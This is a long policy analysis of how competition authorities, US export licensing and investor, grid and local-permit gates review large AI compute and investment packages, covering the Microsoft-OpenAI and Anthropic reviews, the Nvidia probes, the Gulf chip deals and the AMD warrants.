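The CMA found in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since its first investment in 2019, and Microsoft agreed. But the law normally requires the CMA to act within four months of a deal's completion, or of its main facts becoming public. The CMA saw no reason to investigate in 2019 because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. By the time the partnership had become important, the CMA could review it only if Microsoft's influence had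 since increased to de facto control.

The CMA suspected that such a move had happened in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave. After reading internal documents, the CMA decided that Microsoft had influenced these events but had not driven them.

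The evidence about compute was stronger. The CMA found that Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI because it controlled the machines OpenAI needed. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence, but in September 2024 it changed its account and gave examples of Microsoft using its leverage. A developer that depends on a supplier has reason not to complain about it, so an authority should be cautious about relying on the developer's first answer. The CMA removed many details from the published decision at the companies' request, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how strong the pressure was.

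In January 2025, while the review was still open, Microsoft gave up part of its exclusivity. For most new capacity, it kept only a right of first refusal, meaning the right to supply OpenAI before anyone else could. OpenAI was also free to pursue Stargate, a project to build data centres with other investors. The CMA relied particularly on these changes when it concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. It did not claim to have caused them, and OpenAI's need for more compute may be enough to explain them. Even so, the case shows that companies can change a package enough to affect the result before a formal inquiry begins.

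Under the rules at the time, the CMA could review Amazon's partnership with Anthropic only if Anthropic's UK turnover exceeded £70 million or the two companies together supplied at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. In *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA found that neither test was met, so it never decided whether Amazon's $4 billion investment, supply of compute and right to advise Anthropic's managers together gave Amazon material influence over Anthropic.

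CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, had argued to the CMA that the case was weak. It said the two companies in the deal overlapped only in developing foundation models (large general-purpose models), where the CMA itself had counted more than 300 competitors. That count is a poor measure of competition at the frontier, where few companies can afford to compete.

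The CMA examined more of the substance in Google's case. According to its *Summary of phase 1 decision*, it looked for influence through shareholder rights, compute, distribution and funding, and found no sign that Google could materially influence Anthropic. Anthropic's UK turnover was again below £70 million.

Parliament has since changed the size tests. In January 2025 the turnover threshold rose to £100 million, but a deal can now also meet the size tests if one party already has at least a 33% share of supply and more than £350 million of UK turnover. The other party needs only a link to the UK, and the two need not sell the same thing. The new test could therefore cover a dominant chip supplier that invests in a customer. It would not have given the CMA jurisdiction over the Google deal, because the supplier must still gain at least material influence.

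### The Justice Department's investigation of Nvidia

In June 2024 the American agencies reportedly divided the work, with the Justice Department taking Nvidia and the FTC taking Microsoft and OpenAI. Liberal.gr's *Nvidia* summarised the complaints that The Information reported that August. Some customers feared that Nvidia would charge them more, or sell them fewer chips, if they also bought from its competitors. One rival claimed that customers paid less for chips if they also bought Nvidia's cables. Another claimed that Nvidia limited how many chips a customer could buy unless the customer bought other products too. Nvidia replied that it wins on merit, obeys the law and leaves customers free to choose.

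The investigation has since grown. *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, an October 2026 Reuters report on NDTV, cites two people familiar with the investigation. They said that recent questions covered Nvidia's acquisitions, investments and sales practices, and whether it had pressured customers. Officials had explored whether Nvidia unfairly offered larger allocations of AI chips to customers that also bought its networking equipment and processors from Groq, a chip start-up whose technology Nvidia licensed in 2025. They had also asked whether Nvidia could use its planned $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to harm rivals. Nvidia declined to comment, but it has promised that Hugging Face will keep working with other chipmakers.

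The Justice Department is separately investigating whether Nvidia arranged the Groq deal to avoid merger review. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence and hired Groq's chief executive, but did not buy the company. The Indian Express reports that the department has sent a formal demand for information and could fine Nvidia, but probably would not undo the deal. Nvidia says the deal is good for innovation and consumers.

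A fine for failing to make a required merger filing might not deter much. American law allows a penalty of about $53,000 a day, or some $19 million for a year. Nvidia's revenue in the six months to July 2026 averaged about $19 million every half hour.

NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens* reports that two administration officials separately told Semafor in November 2026 about an antitrust investigation of Nvidia, but it does not say what the investigation covered. Yeni Şafak's *US subpoenas Nvidia in alleged China chip smuggling investigations* describes Nvidia as a potential witness, not a target, in the separate criminal cases about chip smuggling.

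All these accounts of the antitrust work rely on anonymous sources, and no court has tested the allegations. None of the accounts shows that the department is examining Nvidia's investment in OpenAI or its Ohio guarantees, although the word "investments" is broad enough to include both.

### Would a supplier starve its customers' rivals?

A theory of harm is an account of how a deal would damage competition. The theory critics raise most often is that a supplier with a stake in one developer would deny chips or cloud capacity to other developers. An authority would have to show that the supplier could do this and would profit from it.

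In the 5 GW example, suppose the supplier owns 10% of the developer and refuses to sell 1 GW of hardware to a competing developer. At Nvidia's gross margin of 75%, the supplier gives up about $26 billion of profit on a $35 billion sale. Its stake would make up for that loss only if the refusal raised the developer's value by more than $260 billion, which is implausible. But if chips are so scarce that another customer will buy the same hardware at the same price, the refusal costs the supplier nothing, and even a small gain on its shares makes refusing worthwhile. The strength of the theory therefore depends on how scarce chips are, which can change within a year.

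Computing power was in short supply when the FTC's staff collected their documents. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed short bursts of computing. This could be because the company favoured a partner, or because the biggest customers booked first in an ordinary shortage. The staff did not know whether the problem had continued.

Suppliers can defend these deals by arguing that large early commitments pay for capacity that would not otherwise exist, and that investment creates competitors. Amazon made the second argument after its UK review, when it said its money helps "spur entry and competition" (Jersey Evening Post, *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*). This is persuasive for Anthropic, which has become one of OpenAI's main rivals with money from Amazon and Google. It does little to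 answer the allegation about Nvidia's chip allocations. Chips and networking equipment may well work better together, but while that would justify a discount for buying both, it would not justify allocating fewer chips to customers who want only the chips.

The CMA was also concerned that Microsoft might harm competition by keeping OpenAI's models from rival cloud and software companies. In early 2023 OpenAI consulted Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead, but OpenAI did reach a deal with Apple. Because the CMA had no jurisdiction, it never decided whether such restrictions harmed competition.

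### When does a long contract lock out other suppliers?

A package can also tie the developer to one supplier, so that competing chipmakers and cloud companies lose a customer they need to grow. Spending commitments do this by contract. Technology also makes switching harder, because software written for one kind of chip may need rewriting for another. The FTC staff found signs that OpenAI was still moving its systems to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after it had agreed to do so.

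Courts judge an exclusive contract partly by how much of the market it closes to competitors. If developers installed 40 GW and one exclusive site took 4.25 GW, as planned in Ohio, other chipmakers would lose access to about 11% of demand. American courts have seldom objected to exclusive contracts covering less than roughly 30% to 40% of a market. Four such sites would cover about 43%, so an authority that reviewed each contract separately could miss the combined effect.

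Long contracts can support joint work on chips, which may lower costs. They also protect whoever builds the data centre from hold-up, where a customer demands better terms after the money has been spent. That is a strong defence of a long contract if the equipment would be worth little to anyone else. But in a document that the FTC's staff obtained, one cloud company said it expected to be able to resell the capacity or use it internally if its partner defaulted. A company in that position has less need of a long exclusive term, though the same may not be true of a campus of several gigawatts.

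### What does the supplier learn?

Suppliers that build their own models can use confidential information from the developers they supply. They can see from a developer's revenue which products are worth copying, and get some idea of the size of its next model from its order for next year's chips. In one partnership, the companies exchanged employees, whom one respondent called "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. This concern applies more directly to Google, Microsoft and Amazon than to Nvidia, which is mainly a chip company.

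Some information sharing is necessary. A cloud company needs a forecast of demand to build the right data centre, engineers cannot design a chip for a model they know nothing about, and an investor needs to see accounts. None of this requires the supplier's own model developers to see the information, so an authority can focus on who inside the supplier receives it. A supplier that refused to separate its model developers from the teams that need the information would struggle to defend this as a technical necessity.

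### What could an authority order?

An authority that had jurisdiction and proved harm could block the share purchase or make the supplier sell its stake. That would remove the supplier's financial interest in one developer but leave the supply contract in place. Changing the contract would probably address the other harms better. An authority could shorten an exclusive term, let the developer buy some of its chips elsewhere, or forbid the supplier from making chip allocations depend on other purchases. It could also require an information barrier between the staff who handle a customer's data and those who build competing models.

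Rules about behaviour need continuous checking. A monitor would need a supplier's order book, delivery dates and reasons for prioritising some customers to tell whether it was allocating scarce chips fairly. A required sale of shares is simpler to verify but can take years to achieve. After du Pont lost in 1957, litigation over the remedy continued until 1961, when the Supreme Court required the company to sell its General Motors shares. Chip suppliers now release a new generation every year or two, so a similar delay could span at least two generations of chips.

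If a package proceeds in steps, an authority could allow the first share purchase and require notice before each later one. It could then check whether other chipmakers were still winning orders. In the 5 GW example, if the authority blocked the purchases after step two, the developer would have to find $30 billion elsewhere for the last 3 GW.

### Safety questions outside competition law

A competition authority must show harm to competition to block an investment. It has no power to ask whether a model could help someone build a weapon, whether the developer has tested it properly, or whether thieves could steal it. It also cannot refuse the next gigawatt of computing capacity because the developer might lose control of what it trains there. Even if its investigators found alarming documents about safety, it could not block the investment on that ground.

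Competition authorities can consider safety in some limited cases. Safety can be part of a product's quality, so an authority could object that a deal would weaken competition to build safer models. The FTC also enforces consumer-protection law and could act against false claims about safety. In Britain, ministers can block some investments on national-security grounds under a separate law, but the CMA cannot. None of these powers allows a general review of how dangerous a model is.

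Competition law can work against a safety policy. A remedy that gave more developers access to chips would be a success for the competition authority, but it could also increase the number of companies able to train dangerous models. And if two developers agreed to delay their next gigawatt of computing capacity for safety reasons, they could face an investigation, because competition authorities have long treated agreements between rivals to limit output as one of the most serious offences.

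## What happens when a government makes investment a condition of chip supply?

A government that controls chip exports can negotiate the whole package and withhold the chips until the terms suit it, which no competition authority can do. The United States did this with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia in 2025. Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East* explains that American companies had needed licences to send advanced chips to parts of the Middle East since October 2023, because officials feared that Chinese companies would obtain them there. The Trump administration offered licences in return for investment in American data centres, promises to keep the chips from China, and capacity for American companies at the new Gulf sites.

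### What each side offered

The American and Emirati governments agreed a framework in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes its reported terms. The UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips a year. American firms such as Microsoft and Oracle would use 400,000 in the UAE, and the other 100,000 would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser.

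*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that by December 2025 OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 similar chips on a little over 200 megawatts. At that rate, 500,000 chips need about 1 gigawatt.

OpenAI stands to gain from the largest project, a campus near Abu Dhabi called Stargate UAE. G42 pays for the site and builds it, while OpenAI and other American companies expect to run the computing. The plan is for 5 GW in total, starting with 1 GW. Chavez reports that this first gigawatt should hold around 100,000 chips. If each chip drew as much power as at Abilene, they would use only about a fifth of that gigawatt, so the number of chips shows what a licence allows better than the gigawatts do.

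The UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, though The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) notes that the country has not divided this sum into specific projects. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes a narrower duty that reportedly came with the chip licences. For every dollar spent on AI infrastructure at home, the buyer's country had to invest a dollar in AI infrastructure in the United States. At the invented example's $50 billion per gigawatt, the full 5 GW campus would require $250 billion of matching investment in the United States, or about 18% of the pledge.

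The Saudi party to the deals is Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain planned to buy 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips as a first step and to run them itself. Humain and Amazon also agreed to invest more than $5 billion together in a separate site, where Amazon would operate the cloud service. Chavez considers the Nvidia project riskier for the United States because no American company would run the machines.

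### The licences, release by release

The Commerce Department did not release all the chips at once.

| Date | Who could receive chips | Amount | Reported or published conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | American companies with projects in the UAE | Part of the yearly 500,000 | Approved American operators run the data centres; the UAE matches its spending in the United States |
| 19 November 2025 | G42 and Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300 chips each, or the equivalent | Security and reporting requirements, with the details withheld |
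| 10 July 2026 | UAE government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies | No stated ceiling | A place on an approved list; G42's and Core42's places expire in April 2027 |

The 500,000 chips cited in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* are the framework's yearly ceiling, not the size of the October release. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the condition that approved American operators must manage the data centres. The October release included nothing for G42. People familiar with the licences told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Star, that further licences would depend partly on how the UAE's investment plans unfolded.

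G42 had to wait about six weeks. NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* reports that in November the department approved up to 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain, provided that both met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". That limit was about a third of G42's planned yearly share and almost twice Humain's announced first order. Global Trade Alert's *Commerce Department authorizes advanced chip exports to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025) gives the same date and quantities. The wider agreements included terms against passing technology to rival states, but NDTV Profit's sources would not describe the security conditions on the chips.

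We therefore know what the department asked for, but not what evidence it accepted. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the terms for his company's licences "very strict", but Microsoft had just received valuable licences and had reason to stress how hard they were to get. None of the reported conditions concerned what the models running on the chips could do.

The UAE's ambassador to Washington said the first chips under the agreement arrived in May 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. That was a year after the two governments announced the framework.

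### From licences to a list

In July 2026 BIS largely stopped deciding on releases for the UAE one by one. The new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), moved the UAE into the group of countries with the easiest access to controlled American goods. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), press coverage overstated the change, because the rule widens access to licence exceptions but keeps the underlying licence requirements.

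AI chips still need a licence unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list includes UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies. The American companies on it are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The Jerusalem Post cites a Wall Street Journal report that the change removes limits on Microsoft's and OpenAI's planned data centres. Experts cited in the report say the chip access alone could be worth billions of dollars.

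Once a company is on the list, BIS no longer has a next tranche to hold back. It could remove the company from the list, but that is a much bigger step than delaying one shipment and would disrupt a site already in use.

BIS kept more control over G42 and Core42, whose approval ends automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS expects the two to become US companies by then or to apply again, but the rule does not define what would make G42 a US company. Moving G42's legal domicile to the United States would make the company easier for American prosecutors and courts to reach, but would not by itself change who has access to its machines.

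Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. According to the Federal Register text, they weigh national security and foreign policy case by case, including the applicant's record and ability to comply. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls the process "undefined", and the rule does not specify what evidence would be enough.

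The remote-access rule of November 2026 kept this arrangement for the Emirates. The July rule already contained the UAE's licence requirement, although Holland & Knight describe it as new. The November rule did change the legal basis. BIS had previously relied on a worldwide licence requirement that it enforced only for certain countries, and the new rule replaced this with requirements for named destinations and groups of countries.

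Companies on the list must still follow rules about how they use the chips. If G42 provided more than the permitted amount of computing to a Chinese company, its supplier would need a licence even though G42 is approved. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower export status. This threat gives the agency some leverage over the Emirati government even where individual shipments no longer need approval.

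### The rule that Commerce withdrew

After the Gulf licences and before the July list, the Commerce Department considered imposing similar terms on buyers in most of the world. In late February 2026, it sent a draft rule to the White House office that reviews regulations. The draft's requirements rose with the size of the order, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change*. The power figures in the table use Abilene's ratio.

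| GB300 chips | Approximate power | What the draft required |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | Up to 2 megawatts | A simplified export process |
| 1,000 to 200,000 | 2 to 400 megawatts | Authorisation before applying for a licence, disclosure of how the buyer would use the site, and inspections |
| 200,000 or more for one organisation in one country | 400 megawatts or more | Talks with the US government, national-security assurances from the buyer's government, and investment in American AI infrastructure |

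The top threshold would have given buyers a strong incentive to stay just below it. At $50 billion per gigawatt, a site with 200,000 chips costs about $20 billion. If the rule had copied the dollar-for-dollar terms reported in the Gulf, crossing the threshold by a single chip would have triggered a duty to invest $20 billion. A buyer could have stopped at 199,000 chips or divided the order among affiliates. A duty that applied only to spending above the threshold would have avoided that jump.

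The draft disappeared from the government's tracking system on a Friday in March, without explanation. An American official told Reuters that it had never got beyond an early stage. Tom's Hardware suggests that officials disagreed about how to balance security against wider sales of American technology, but this is the site's own interpretation. The site also criticised the draft for placing heavier burdens on long-standing allies, giving them more reason to look for other suppliers. Companies in countries such as Britain had faced few limits under the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and was never enforced by BIS.

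### Packages that the government promotes

The American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, uses package review to promote exports. Groups of companies can propose a complete set of American technology for a foreign market, including chips and servers, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications. They must name the target countries, explain who will build, own and operate the data centres, and list the federal support they want. The Commerce secretary selects proposals after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the White House science office. The Economic Diplomacy Action Group, made up of officials from several agencies, then coordinates diplomatic help and financing such as loans and guarantees.

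The order requires proposals to be complete and to comply with export law, but it doesn't specify how to rank complete proposals. In October 2025 the Commerce Department was still asking companies how to run the programme, and Chavez found that many practical details remained undefined. These early documents describe the programme's design and contain no results to compare with the Gulf deals.

Chavez objects that the order assigns nobody to monitor how foreign operators use the technology after export. This gap matters more because the government may also be lending to the project. If the government discovers a violation, cutting off the chip supply could cause the project to default on that loan, much as a supplier that owns shares in a customer loses money by reporting it.

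### How much is the investment worth?

Matching investment costs a foreign buyer less than the amount invested, because the buyer owns what it builds or buys in the United States. Tom's Hardware therefore overstated the burden when it argued that the requirement would double the cost of the chips. Suppose a buyer spends $50 billion on 1 GW at home and another $50 billion on an American site. If the American site earns a normal return, the buyer's main extra burden is raising the second $50 billion. If the site turns out to be worth 10% less than it cost, the buyer has lost $5 billion, equivalent to a 10% surcharge on the gigawatt at home.

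A buyer in a hurry might accept that loss. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay reduces the lifetime value of a typical 100-megawatt American data centre by about $543 million. If the loss is proportional to size, delaying 1 GW by a year costs about $5.4 billion. The comparison is rough because their model is for a smaller site in another country, but it explains why the power to delay a licence is worth so much in a negotiation.

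It is unclear whether the matching condition brings the United States any new investment. The UAE announced its $1.4 trillion pledge in March 2025, two months before the chip framework, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, had joined OpenAI's Stargate project in the United States in January. If the UAE can count money it would have invested anyway, the condition costs it little and brings the United States little new investment. An overseer would need a list of qualifying projects, with dates and amounts, and some way to tell which depended on the licences.

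In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) announced that the UAE had "reaffirmed" its promise to make matching investments. Neither the announcement nor the rule gives the amount spent so far or a deadline. The agency also said in the rule that it intends to look favourably on licence applications for chip exports to the UAE that involve MGX.

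### Does investment make the chips more secure?

There is a reasonable argument for making investment in the United States a condition of chip supply. An investor with large assets there has something to lose if it breaks its promises, so the investment can work like a security deposit. It doesn't, however, show who is using the chips in a place like Abu Dhabi.

Chavez worries that the investment could also put pressure on the American side. If Gulf money pays for American data centres, American companies and officials may avoid disputes that could put the money at risk. For example, if inspectors found that a Gulf partner had let a Chinese company use its chips while it was still paying for a large American campus, the government would have to weigh acting on the violation against the risk of losing the campus. According to NDTV Profit, some Trump administration officials also had doubts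 about the Gulf deals because both countries still had ties to China.

The government argues that the package rests on a much wider relationship with the UAE. In the July rule, BIS cited the country's military cooperation with the United States, including during Operation Epic Fury, and its system for controlling sensitive trade. BIS also has an export-control officer there. Chavez accepts part of this case. He thinks refusing to supply the Gulf would leave the market to Chinese companies such as Huawei, and he sees G42's break with its Chinese partners as a serious step. A contract between a chip supplier and a data-centre owner would probably not have led G42, a state-backed company, to make that break.

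Microsoft's earlier partnership with G42 shows how security terms can be put in writing and assigned to people to carry out. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. The two companies also signed a binding assurance agreement, with input from both governments. It set up a joint compliance committee that should meet every quarter, and it provided for financial penalties and arbitration in London. Microsoft has said that G42 must check its customers and exclude Chinese companies. The text is secret, and the agreement appears to cover only the systems that Microsoft operates. As of October 2025, Stargate UAE, a far larger project, had no equivalent agreement.

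The United States also created a standard security review that did not involve investment. From 2024, foreign data centres could apply to become Validated End Users, which would let them receive chips under a general authorisation. Silicon reports that applicants had to disclose their current and potential customers, submit to inspections by American officials and accept limits on quantity. A year later, Chavez found no sign that any Gulf company had received this status, perhaps because governments preferred special deals or because the requirements were too strict. The November 2026 rule abolished the programme.

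Even a well-checked licence can become outdated as a site grows, which Chavez calls drift. In his example, a Gulf operator starts with 100,000 licensed chips and later adds a few thousand more, then extra power and cooling, then another building. Each addition complies with the rules, but American officials never review the much larger site as a whole. If the operator's chip count grew by 10% a year, it would reach about 161,000 after five years. An overseer could prevent this by setting a total at which the site needs a fresh review. The July list sets no such total for the companies on it.

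### Legal footing, secrecy and favouritism

Congress lets BIS restrict exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy. Foreign policy is a broad category, but building more data centres in the United States is mainly an economic aim. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also bars the government from charging a fee for considering a licence, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. A matching-investment requirement is easier to defend against the fee and tax objections than a payment to the Treasury, because the investor keeps the asset.

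A court may never consider whether these conditions are legal. The same act exempts BIS from the usual duty to consult the public before making a rule, and it bars most ordinary court challenges to the agency's decisions. The supplier and the buyer have the most at stake but little reason to sue, because the supplier wants the sale and the buyer wants the chips. The people most likely to object are competitors left out of the deal and members of the public, who often don't know its terms.

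Some secrecy is justified, since publishing a site's security measures could help a thief. That reason doesn't apply to the amount of matching investment, the number of chips delivered or the date of the last inspection. Without that information, an outsider cannot tell whether the government delayed a licence because of a security failure or because an investment was late.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to rule out. OpenAI and xAI are on the July list, which lets them receive chips in the UAE without a licence, but their competitor Anthropic is not. Its absence doesn't prove bias, because Anthropic may have had no plans that required approval, and it can apply. But BIS did not explain in the rule why it chose these eight companies, and a rejected applicant would have no published standard for comparing its case with theirs.

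## Who already approves compute one step at a time?

Many decisions inside the United States already release compute in steps, as the Gulf chip licences do. Investors hand over shares or money as a developer reaches agreed milestones. Utilities and local officials approve power and buildings site by site, and a developer may hold back its own training run until it is satisfied with the safeguards. In each case, the next step or payment has to wait until someone accepts that a condition has been met.

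| Gate | Unit | Test | Who decides | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's warrants for OpenAI and Meta | Gigawatts of AMD chips | Purchases, AMD's share price, and undisclosed technical and commercial conditions | AMD and its customer, under their contract | The customer does not get that tranche of shares |
| Amazon's and Google's conditional investments in Anthropic | An instalment of money | Commercial or performance targets | The investor and Anthropic, under their contract | Anthropic does not get that instalment |
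| Grid connection | Megawatts at one site | Whether the network can carry the load, and who pays for upgrades | The utility and grid operator, under regulators' rules | A delay, a smaller connection or a larger bill |
| Local permits | A building or a set of generators | Land use, water, noise and air pollution | City, county or state officials | The owner redesigns, moves or drops the project |
| OpenAI's hold on training | A training run | Dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them | OpenAI | The run waits |

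### How AMD's warrant works

In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics chips, and planned to deploy 6 GW of them. AMD gave OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the SEC, OpenAI is bound to buy only the first gigawatt. The warrant gives OpenAI a reason to buy the other five.

OpenAI earns the shares in batches. The first batch vests after AMD delivers the first gigawatt, and the last only when purchases reach 6 GW. AMD's share price must also hit targets that rise to $600 for the final batch. OpenAI must then meet further "technical and commercial conditions" before it can buy the vested shares.

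AMD blacked out the schedules that contain the size of each tranche and those further conditions. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate what any particular gigawatt releases, but they can work out an average. At $600 a share:

average value per gigawatt = (160 million shares ÷ 6) × $600 ≈ $16 billion

OpenAI would pay about $267,000 for those shares. The real amounts could differ a lot between steps. If the first tranche held only 10 million shares, the first gigawatt would release shares worth $6 billion, and each later gigawatt would release an average of $18 billion worth.

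The reward has also grown since the companies signed. AMD's shares traded near $165 at the announcement, according to finanzen.at's *AMD Has Promised OpenAI and Meta Up to 320 Million Shares* (2026). At that price, the reward averaged only $4.4 billion per gigawatt. The shares first closed above $600 on 21 September 2026, which may meet the hardest price condition, but the secret schedule could require more than a single day's close.

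AMD and OpenAI agreed to treat the warrant as a "sales discount or allowance" for tax purposes. A package reviewer can likewise subtract the warrant's value from the price of the chips. AMD doesn't publish that price, but if it charged the $35 billion per gigawatt that Nvidia quotes for its own hardware, shares worth $16 billion would amount to a 46% discount. At $165 a share, the discount would have been about 13%. OpenAI's incentive to buy another gigawatt has more than tripled without anyone reviewing the change.

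AMD disclosed in its quarterly report that no shares had vested by 27 June 2026. In the following quarter, AMD took a $1.07 billion charge for the warrants as shipments began to increase, according to Business Standard's *AMD's OpenAI, Meta chip deals trigger $1 billion quarterly charge*. AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, told analysts that the company would give more guidance in 2027 on when its customers might meet the conditions.

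### Meta's warrant and its imitators

Meta got a warrant of the same size in February 2026. The first tranche vests when AMD has shipped 1 GW and the last when Meta has bought 6 GW, according to the AMD notice reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. The share-price targets again rise to $600. (Business Standard reported that Meta's warrant has no such targets, but AMD's own filings contradict this.)

If both customers earned all their shares, they would receive 320 million, or about 16% of AMD after the new shares were issued. Other shareholders would own a smaller part of the company in exchange for the orders. The price targets give those shareholders some protection, since AMD doesn't have to hand over the final tranches while its share price is below them.

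The value of Meta's chip orders is less clear. Business Standard put it at up to $60 billion over five years, but Meta's full warrant would be worth $96 billion at $600 a share. Either the rise in AMD's shares has made the incentive worth more than the chips, or the $60 billion figure is too low. On a call published by AMD (2026), Hu put the value at "significant double digit billions of dollars per gigawatt", which is at least $60 billion for 6 GW and probably much more.

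Other chip companies have copied the method. Business Standard lists warrants from Cerebras to OpenAI, from Marvell to Google and from Qualcomm to Amazon, each connected to large purchases. AMD also has a chip deal with Anthropic, but in that deal AMD invests in its customer.

### What do investors' gates reward?

AMD described its warrant as an "incentive for OpenAI to make substantial purchases". OpenAI loses any shares it has not earned by 5 October 2030. If it had bought 4 GW by then and delayed the rest because it was worried about its models, it would lose 53 million shares, assuming the shares are spread evenly across the gigawatts. Those shares would be worth $32 billion at $600 each. The warrant has no published exception for safety delays.

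A large order may also raise AMD's share price, which could help OpenAI meet the price condition. The two companies can waive a condition by written agreement without asking anyone else.

It is harder to show how much the warrant speeds up OpenAI's purchases. Bob O'Donnell, an analyst quoted by Business Standard, accepts that incentives played a role in AMD's sales but thinks pent-up demand for an alternative to Nvidia mattered more. If he is right, OpenAI would have bought many of the chips anyway, and the shares are partly a windfall. The warrant would then be a poor bargain for AMD's shareholders, but it still wouldn't act as a check on OpenAI.

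How to count the gigawatts is also open to dispute. OpenAI can earn shares through chips bought by approved third parties, which can include cloud companies. In November 2026 the cloud company TensorWave announced a six-year deal to provide OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD-based capacity, or about 8% of the 6 GW. According to Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026), the companies did not disclose whether this counts towards the total. TensorWave had 35 megawatts installed at the time, so most of the capacity did not yet exist.

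Competition authorities may be able to review the shares. Under the warrant, AMD cannot issue them until any required merger filing is made and the waiting period ends. The shares for an average gigawatt are worth far more than the filing threshold, though OpenAI might qualify for the exemption for passive investors. Any review would cover OpenAI's stake in AMD and would come after OpenAI had bought the chips.

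Amazon and Google have also made much of their investment in Anthropic conditional. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached commercial milestones. The same month, Google committed $10 billion, with up to $30 billion more if Anthropic met performance targets. Of the $65 billion total, $50 billion (77%) was conditional.

The companies did not publish the targets when they announced the investments. "Commercial" targets probably mean growth in revenue or in use of the investor's cloud, and Anthropic needs more compute for either. The targets protect Amazon and Google from investing the full amount in a business that stops growing. The targets could slow Anthropic down if customers lost interest, but they give it no reason to slow down while sales are strong. Nvidia's unsigned 2025 plan to invest in OpenAI as each gigawatt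 entered service would have had the same effect.

### Can the grid carry another gigawatt?

A utility's refusal has a more immediate effect than an investor's, because chips are useless without electricity. The owner of a planned data centre usually asks the utility for a stated number of megawatts at a particular place. Engineers then simulate the network with the new load, including how it would cope if an important line or power station failed. They identify the equipment that would overload and estimate the cost of upgrading it. Once the parties agree who pays, the utility can connect part of the site and add the rest as it finishes the upgrades.

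In the invented 5 GW example, suppose the third step needs 1 GW but the existing lines can safely carry only 400 MW. The utility might allow 400 MW in 2027 and the other 600 MW when it completes a substation in 2029. This is a real approval of an increment, since the utility applies a technical test and gains little from approving too early. It would apply the same test to a steelworks that wanted the power.

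The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees the interstate transmission network. Its June 2026 orders to six grid operators concern how large electricity users connect to the grid across whole regions. The orders can change how soon a data centre gets power and how much its owner pays, but the commission did not use them to decide whether any particular developer could add its next gigawatt.

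Texas runs most of its grid separately, largely outside the commission's authority. A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, requires a new site that wants 75 megawatts or more to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and disclose whether it has made a similar request elsewhere in the state. Planners need this disclosure because developers often apply in several places and build in only one, which inflates demand forecasts. The law also lets the grid operator cut power to large new sites in an emergency.

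In August 2026 Texas paused data-centre approvals. Such a pause can hold back more capacity than any condition an investor sets, and a developer cannot get around it with money alone. But it delays new sites for careful and reckless developers alike, and it does not affect anything they are already running.

### Local permits

Local officials examine effects that people near a site would notice. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data-centre project that residents feared would strain the city's water and power supplies. The vote did not stop the project, but it led the company to pursue the site outside the city limits, with a cooling system that would use much less water.

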